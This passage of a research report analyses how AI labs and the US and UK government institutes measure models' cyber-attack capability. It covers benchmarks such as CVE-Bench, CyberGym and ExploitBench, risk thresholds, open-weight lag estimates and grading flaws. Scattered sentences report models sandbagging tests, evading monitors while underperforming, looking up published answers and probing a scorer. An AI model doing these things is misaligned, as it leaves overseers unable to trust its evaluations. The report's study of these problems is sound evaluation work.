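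OpenAI also used scores to rule out a Critical rating for smaller models. It ran VulnLMP on GPT-5.6 Sol but, as far as the card reports, not on the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Because the smaller models did worse on tests such as the CTF set, OpenAI reasoned that they could not be Critical if Sol was not. That is reasonable for models of the same family, provided that they rank in the same order on real software as on puzzles.

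In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and the CTF set because both had become saturated, and it also dropped VulnLMP. Seven months earlier, CVE-Bench had been one of three deciding tests. Throughout that time OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench with 34 tasks, so its scores are comparable across its own models but hard to compare with anyone else's.

None of these cards include CyberGym among their cyber tests. OpenAI, which judged risk with a different public suite, used CyberGym to promote its models to defenders, as when it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber.

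### The evidence for Astra's Critical level

There are also two ways for a model to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. It qualifies if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if, given a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had applied the same precautionary reasoning to GPT-5.3-Codex. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

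The two statements differ largely because of tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra real targets. The model received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In the operating-system test, it took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and gain full control of the system from an ordinary user account.

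The benchmark results supported the risk level given to Astra but did not decide it. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that this may be inflated because the model could have seen the historical flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious browser-engine flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It reports that Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

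Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so these results are harder to attribute to memorisation.

Some evidence also counts against the Critical label. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in current software and hardware, and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the successes it reported from expert tests were on one browser and one operating system.

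Irregular may have set tighter limits on time, tools and helper agents than OpenAI did, which could explain some of the disagreement. Two successes do not establish ability across many systems, but they make it hard to argue that Astra's success was confined to old, familiar flaws. Given the harm an underestimate could cause, OpenAI's decision to err toward a higher risk rating is defensible.

### CyberGym at Anthropic, and practice elsewhere

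CyberGym had no comparable role in a formal decision at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, named cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it in the versions in force through 2025. A CyberGym score therefore could not have moved a model to a higher safety level the way the three tests did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

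Anthropic instead presented the score as a measure of usefulness and progress. For Sonnet 4.5, it presented the score as evidence that a model had become good enough at finding and reproducing flaws to help defenders. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic also used the gap between the scores with and without filters to measure the safeguards. The filters would matter much less if the unfiltered score were low.

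Anthropic kept publishing CyberGym results, but it relied on other tests to distinguish between strong models. One was the Firefox test, which separated Opus 4.8 from Mythos Preview far more clearly than CyberGym did. Anthropic based its conclusions about attack ability on tests closer to actual attacks.

A company without a threshold can't be misled by a score that falls just below one, and it can weigh whatever evidence seems most relevant. But outsiders have no rule to hold the company to, and they can't know in advance what result would make it add safeguards.

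Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for cyber attacks, with lower alert thresholds. An alert threshold works much like one of OpenAI's canaries, except that crossing it leads to more testing and preparation before Google treats the model as having reached the level. In 2025, Google reported, based on internal challenges, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first cyber level but not the level itself.

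Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, starts from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network. Meta uses test results to help judge whether its model would make the outcome possible, but the framework doesn't tie that outcome to a particular score on a public benchmark.

Chinese developers have mostly published cyber scores as measures of performance. Their recent open-weight models have high reported CyberGym scores, but these are not known to have affected any decision on safeguards or release. A developer that found a dangerous capability after releasing such a model could not restrict access to copies people had already downloaded.

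### Whether a high score can rule a capability in

Early scores were mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. An agent that can break into only four of 40 web applications with known, critical flaws is very unlikely to be able to automate attacks on hardened systems. Such attacks are harder than the test, so any model capable of them should pass it.

The reverse does not follow, since a model can pass an easy test without having the harder skill. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change a developer's mind:

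odds of High after a pass = odds of High before × P(pass if High) / P(pass if not High)

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being High, and that a High model would pass the tests 95 percent of the time. How much the developer learns from the result then depends on how often models below High also pass.

| Chance that a model below High passes | Probability of High after a pass | Probability of High after a fail |
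|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect of saturation. When few weaker models pass, a pass and a failure are both informative. Once nearly all of them pass, a pass barely changes the developer's assessment. CVE-Bench approached saturation in early 2026, when a model that OpenAI judged below High scored 87 percent and one that it treated as High scored 90 percent.

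Ruling out a capability based on test scores assumes that the tests brought out everything the model can do. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound and that better prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more. On CyberGym, changes in scaffold and number of attempts have moved scores by 20 to 40 points. A result of 87 percent from three single attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model falls short of a threshold a few points higher.

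Refusals can also hide ability. When OpenAI compares biology results with its thresholds, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model doesn't look incapable. It does not describe doing the same for CVE-Bench. A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on knowledge questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. If future models did this without instruction, low scores would be much less reassuring.

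A high score can support ruling a capability in if the tasks closely match the capability's definition. CVE-Bench meets this condition better than OpenAI acknowledges. All of its flaws are rated critical, and OpenAI's setup requires an agent both to find a weakness and to exploit it. An agent that does this on the first attempt nine times out of ten is automating discovery and exploitation, which is one of the two ways to meet OpenAI's definition of High capability. OpenAI argues that flaws in web applications matter less in major operations. That may be true of attacks on governments or infrastructure, but such flaws probably do matter to a company whose customer database sits behind a vulnerable web application.

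The stronger objection is that the suite makes the work easier than it is in practice. Its creators included only flaws they could reproduce, the prompt lists the goals that count as success, and no defender monitors the targets. The flaws and their fixes have also been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of them. A score on such a suite overstates success against unfamiliar, defended systems by an unknown amount.

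Astra's browser attack avoids most of these problems, because the flaws were unknown, the software was the current public version and the result was a working exploit. One such result is stronger evidence that a model can carry out such attacks than any percentage on historical flaws, though it doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Such tests need expert supervision and days of computing for each target, and developers must keep the details private until the software's makers have fixed the flaws. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the browser attack, whereas they can rerun CVE-Bench and dispute its grading.

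## Evaluations by government institutes

Two government institutes test AI models independently of the companies that make them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Neither institute sells models, and both have run closed models with the developers' filters switched off, which most outside testers can't do.

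Much of the institutes' published cyber work is about which models lead and how many months behind the others are. CAISI used CVE-Bench for these comparisons in 2025 but had replaced it by mid-2026.

### CVE tests in 2025 and early 2026

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In December it added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and listed the scores of seven models side by side. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles.

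| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

CAISI says it controls the scaffold and the budget so that models' scores are comparable. It measures budgets in weighted tokens, which its DeepSeek report defined as the number of output tokens plus 23 percent of distinct input tokens and 2 percent of total input tokens. The low weight on total input makes sense because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, with a total input of 10 million, uses 415,000 weighted tokens.

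The Cybench scores are averages over repeated runs, so they should be read as pass@1. A single run of 40 puzzles, or a count of puzzles solved at least once, could only give a multiple of 2.5 percent. Scores such as 73.5 and 46.9 percent aren't multiples of 2.5, but they do fit averages over three to five runs. The CVE-Bench scores are probably averages too.

GPT-5 scored 65.6 percent in CAISI's CVE-Bench runs. The closest figure from OpenAI's own runs is 53 percent for GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming, on OpenAI's usual 34 tasks with the zero-day prompt. The 13-point gap has several possible causes, because the models differ and CAISI's December summary doesn't give the CVE-Bench version or the prompt.

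The comparison is cleaner for DeepSeek V3.1, which *CyberEvolver*, a paper by Fudan researchers, also tested on CVE-Bench 2.1. The higher of the model's single-attempt success rates in that paper was 16.9 percent, with the one-day prompt, less than half of CAISI's 36.7 percent. Test conditions alone can therefore more than double a model's CVE-Bench score, so CAISI's figures are only safe to compare with each other.

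In the September comparison, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more cyber and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed models, scored about 30 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench, which supports CAISI's finding. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored only 5.5 points higher than V3.1, too small a gap to be reliable with 40 tasks, and by December Kimi K2 Thinking had passed gpt-oss. The results show a gap between closed and open models at least as clearly as one between American and Chinese models.

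CAISI's assessment that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber, is also debatable. It fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 13.8 points higher on CVE-Bench.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, also tests models on catalogued flaws. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on PACEbench, which has 32 environments: 17 with a single flawed web application, seven with several machines to search, five that require a chain of break-ins, and three behind a web application firewall. Each model had five attempts per environment, using the CAI scaffold, and needed only one success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, breaking into 59 percent of the single applications and scoring 37 percent on the groups of machines and 13 percent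 on the chains. GPT-5.2 broke into 41 percent of the single applications. The team concludes that no model got past a firewall, but its results table gives Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a third of the firewall score, equivalent to breaking into one of the three targets. Without that credit, Sonnet 4.5's overall score would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27, still the highest.

### Why the institutes turned to other tests

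CAISI's July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 lists CVE-Bench and Cybench as "historical benchmarks". CAISI still uses old results on them in its long-run trend lines, but its 2026 assessments of Chinese models include no new scores on either. CyberGym does not appear in those assessments.

AISI had already begun to move away from public tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute went from adapting public CTF puzzles to building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like the one OpenAI uses. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they hardly represented the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI designed the ranges around its models of how AI could cause harm. A government wants to know whether a model can get from a first foothold to control of a company's network, and a suite in which every task is one web application or one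 crash doesn't test that.

Models can also look up or remember the answers to public tests. CAISI caught GPT-5 and o3 looking up published solutions to Cybench puzzles. Cutting off internet access prevents this but doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, though sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. CVE-Bench and CyberGym are exposed to the same problem.

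Saturation was probably another reason. By early 2026, OpenAI's models were scoring close to 90 percent on CVE-Bench, and a suite on which American models all score near the maximum can't measure their lead over other models.

The institutes still test models on real vulnerabilities. ExploitBench, a public suite that CAISI adopted in 2026, uses 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how far a model gets from a crash towards full control. But a growing share of the evidence comes from private tests, which outsiders can't rerun, so readers have to trust the institutes' grading more than they do with CVE-Bench.

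### CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI replaced Cybench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI (2026) used it as the only cyber test in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added ExploitBench two months later. Agents ran in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, limited to one million weighted tokens per puzzle and 300 messages per ExploitBench task.

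| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not listed | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not run | 32%, estimated from a subset |

The ExploitBench score is the share of available milestones that a model reached, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. CAISI disabled the filters on the American closed models but left their trained refusals in place. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers. To check that it had set these models up properly, it reproduced some of their developers' published scores, mainly in science and mathematics.

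To turn such scores into a delay, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the model solves the task with probability

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

CAISI fits the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties to all its results at once, then scales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have a 91 percent chance if it were 400 points stronger. CAISI then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese one.

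In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. It scored 800 points against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. CAISI says its procedure is fairer than a developer choosing which results to report, because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included private ones.

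The eight-month figure is weak evidence about hacking. It covers five fields, including cyber, and CAISI ran only some of the puzzles behind V4 Pro's single cyber score and estimated the rest with the fitted model. V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, so most of its deficit came from other fields.

CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately from its overall ability. It judged the model similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points lower than Opus 4.6 on the CTF set, so "similar" is generous there, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

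The formula also assumes that one number captures a model's cyber ability, so a stronger model should do better on every task, but Mythos Preview scores 16.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and five points lower on the puzzles. Any delay calculated from the combined ability therefore depends on the mix of tests, and adding more exploit-writing tasks would probably have made GLM-5.2's delay longer.

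CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. Anyone who hosts the model can remove the remaining refusals.

### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

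| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 20 of 41, on average | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The more exact ExploitBench percentages and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Last Ones is an AISI range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

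The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the strongest American models but above GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 reached nearly a third of ExploitBench's milestones, making progress on many flaws, but it did not achieve the outcome that gives an attacker control on any of the 41.

Some of these scores are uncertain. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, up from 21.4 percent (standard error 0.9) in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. Chance would not usually produce a rise that large, so the two runs probably differed in setup. The best American score in the earlier report was 57.2 percent. The new average of 76.2 percent presumably comes from newer models, though a difference in setup could also explain part of the increase. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, and the institutes warn that its margin of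 error is wider than for other models.

On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. The institutes infer that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access. They note that the range has no defenders and contains a deliberately built route to the goal.

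The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on the public answers of Anthropic's model would have seen few exploits. This is plausible, but the test results also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot AI did less training on exploit writing than its American rivals.

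The institutes tested the American models without the filters that ordinary customers face. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so it could be more useful than the American models to an attacker without special access, despite being far weaker.

### AISI's estimate of the open-weight delay

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures more directly how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It uses two kinds of test to find the closed model that performs about as well as each new open-weight model, then compares their release dates.

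AISI's narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare models with older ones. Of those 70, 18 suit a technical person without security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

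| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
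| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

AISI's main finding is that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network. Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and hadn't been the strongest closed model for hacking when it came out.

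AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence over a long task. That caution is reasonable, but long tasks are closer to a real attack, so the longer delays may be the ones that matter to defenders. AISI didn't tune its scaffold for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the actual delays may be shorter than measured.

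The four-month figure for narrow skills is fairly credible because CAISI and AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using different tasks. The figure also agrees with the CyberGym scores of GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates a somewhat longer delay of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the later GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined cyber index.

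The gap was smaller in another test. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian-language news report, Vals AI found that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the work on two simulated networks, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. This is a second-hand account of a single comparison, whereas the institutes' results come with published protocols.

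The delay is shorter if measured by the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder reported in April 2026 in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3 finished it once in July, three months later. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and become the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. One completed run in ten shows that a full attack is possible, but the average step reached is a better guide to what a model does reliably.

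AISI treats the delay as the time defenders have to prepare. It warns that the estimate covers progress up to February 2026 and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 suggests that they had not done so by July.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both always solved. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If the attacker can check for success, this narrows the practical gap on any task the cheaper model can sometimes solve.

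### The hardened network

After its April test of Mythos Preview, AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the institute planned harder ranges. AISI spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and published results on December 1, 2026.

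Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, protected internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The agent had to obtain the credentials of the research zone's top administrator. It started with only that objective and had no login details or internet access.

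| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

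Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78 percent, but only on this network. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same summer but the previous generation, never succeeded. AISI says the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools in ways it had not seen on earlier ranges.

A setup error weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network. A misconfigured router let them reach internal servers from their starting machine, so they began in roughly the position of an attacker who is already inside, though without a password. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, as seems likely, the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists further limits:

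- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- One important Windows protection for credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The missing defenders and the router error made the test easier than an attack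 on a well-run company, but ordinary companies often have old, unpatched systems that Zero Energy lacked.

Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027, based on a delay of four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AISI's broader range of four to seven months would give January to April 2027. But AISI had said it couldn't predict this kind of jump, and on The Last Ones the delay was already at the long end for GLM-5.2 and longer for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

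## Audits, leaked answers and the ceiling on scores

Developers and institutes act on published success rates, and most documented errors in those rates made agents look better than they were. CVE-Bench's first version counted some failed attacks as successes, and agents have found published answers online. Companies have also tuned whole systems to CyberGym until few of its tasks remained unsolved. Other errors lowered scores, but researchers have measured those less.

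### Failed attacks that CVE-Bench credited

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of AI agents and applies it to ten popular ones. The checklist covers whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether completing the task requires the skill being tested. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on each count. In one of them, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

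The team also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, which several of its members had built, and found two serious faults in the grading. One concerned a kind of SQL injection in which the attacker tells the database to pause and infers its contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. A command can appear there without running, so an attack that extracted nothing could pass.

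The other fault was in how the benchmark graded the goal of making the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly. The team became suspicious because an agent running GPT-4o kept solving a task that should have been hard for it.

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe the repairs:

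| Fault in the first version | Tasks | Fall in success rates after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commands counted even if they never ran | 9 | up to 32.5% |
| Agents could contact the forbidden server themselves | 3 | up to 10% |
| A failed login counted as a successful one | 2 | not given |
| The administrator's page was open to anyone | 1 | not given |
| Three tasks used one program, and its other flaws stayed open | 3 | not given |

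The 32.5 and 10 percent figures make sense if they are success rates on the affected tasks alone. They can't be falls in the score for the whole suite, because nine tasks are only 22.5 percent of 40 and three are 7.5 percent. The best agents in the original tests had also solved just 12.5 percent of the suite. If the figures do cover only the affected tasks, the two main repairs would lower a 40-task score by about eight points at most.

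Eight points would still be a large part of the original scores. The score of T-Agent, the team of specialist agents, is the most open to doubt, because most of its successes with the zero-day prompt consisted of reading the database. It had the scanning tool sqlmap, which sends pause commands while it probes a site, so some of those successes may have been only probes.

At the start of each run, the containers in version 2.0 also generate new secret strings for agents to steal. The first version used the same strings in every run, so they could have appeared in a newer model's training data.

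The best-known CVE-Bench scores, the original GPT-4o rates and OpenAI's results, come from the old version. These include GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 percent from February 2026, at least two months after version 2.0 became available. The much lower *CyberEvolver* rates, at most 18 percent for a single zero-day attempt, come from version 2.1.

The repairs touched at most 18 tasks, so they can't explain all of that gap. Even if all 18 were among the 34 that OpenAI ran, and GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all of them falsely, its corrected score would be about 37 percent, still twice the best of the four *CyberEvolver* rates. The real correction is probably much smaller, since a strong model can often extract the data properly. The 37 percent figure doesn't account for the fixed secrets, whose effect is unknown.

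CAISI found a different problem with scores on its private version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with its own. In late 2025 it used a language model to search the records of past runs for cheating, and people checked the results. Among the 15 tasks in this search, at least five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, had caused the required effect without using the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to trigger an infinite loop in the server but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to take a site offline, but it doesn't show whether the model can exploit a published flaw.

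CAISI planned to adopt the version 2.0 repairs, so its September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models came before them. CAISI also gives agents a copy of the target's source code, which probably helps explain why DeepSeek V3.1 did so much better in CAISI's tests than in *CyberEvolver*, whose agents saw the applications only from outside.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation tried to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

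### Flaws that a model may have met in training

A model's training data ends at a certain date, its cutoff. If a model remembers published flaws, it should do better on those that became public before its cutoff than on later ones. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the four models that had more than 50 CyberGym tasks on the later side. They found no significant difference for any of them:

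| Model | Flaws public before the cutoff | Flaws public after the cutoff | p-value | Chance of detecting a halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | about 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | about 45% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | about 25% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | under 10% |

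The last column is a rough calculation, not taken from the paper, of how often the comparison would give a significant result if the true rate on the later flaws were half the rate on the earlier ones. The standard error of the gap between two rates is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of earlier and later tasks. GPT-4.1 solved only 9.7 percent of the earlier tasks, and its standard error is 2.6 points, so the gap has to exceed about five points, or about half that rate, to be significant. Its observed rate fell by more than 40 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

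The four results are more informative together. If each model had done as well on the later flaws as on the earlier ones, they would have solved about 36 of the later tasks in total. If memory had doubled their success on the earlier flaws, they would have solved about 18. They actually solved 32. The counts aren't independent, because the models faced many of the same tasks, but they make it unlikely that memory produced half of the models' successes on the earlier flaws. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

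Wang and colleagues gave two other reasons for doubting that memory mattered. Building an input that crashes a particular program takes long reasoning that doesn't appear in public records, and all the success rates were low. The second reason no longer applies, now that scores exceed 80 percent.

The comparison would have more statistical power at a success rate of 80 percent, where a fall of about ten points would usually be significant with 142 later tasks. But CyberGym's newest flaw became public in April 2025, and the first model to pass 80 percent came out a year later. Models that recent have probably trained on data from after April 2025, which would leave no later tasks to compare. A new test would require collecting newer flaws in the same way, writing descriptions of them and running the model on both sets. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a model scoring above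 80 percent.

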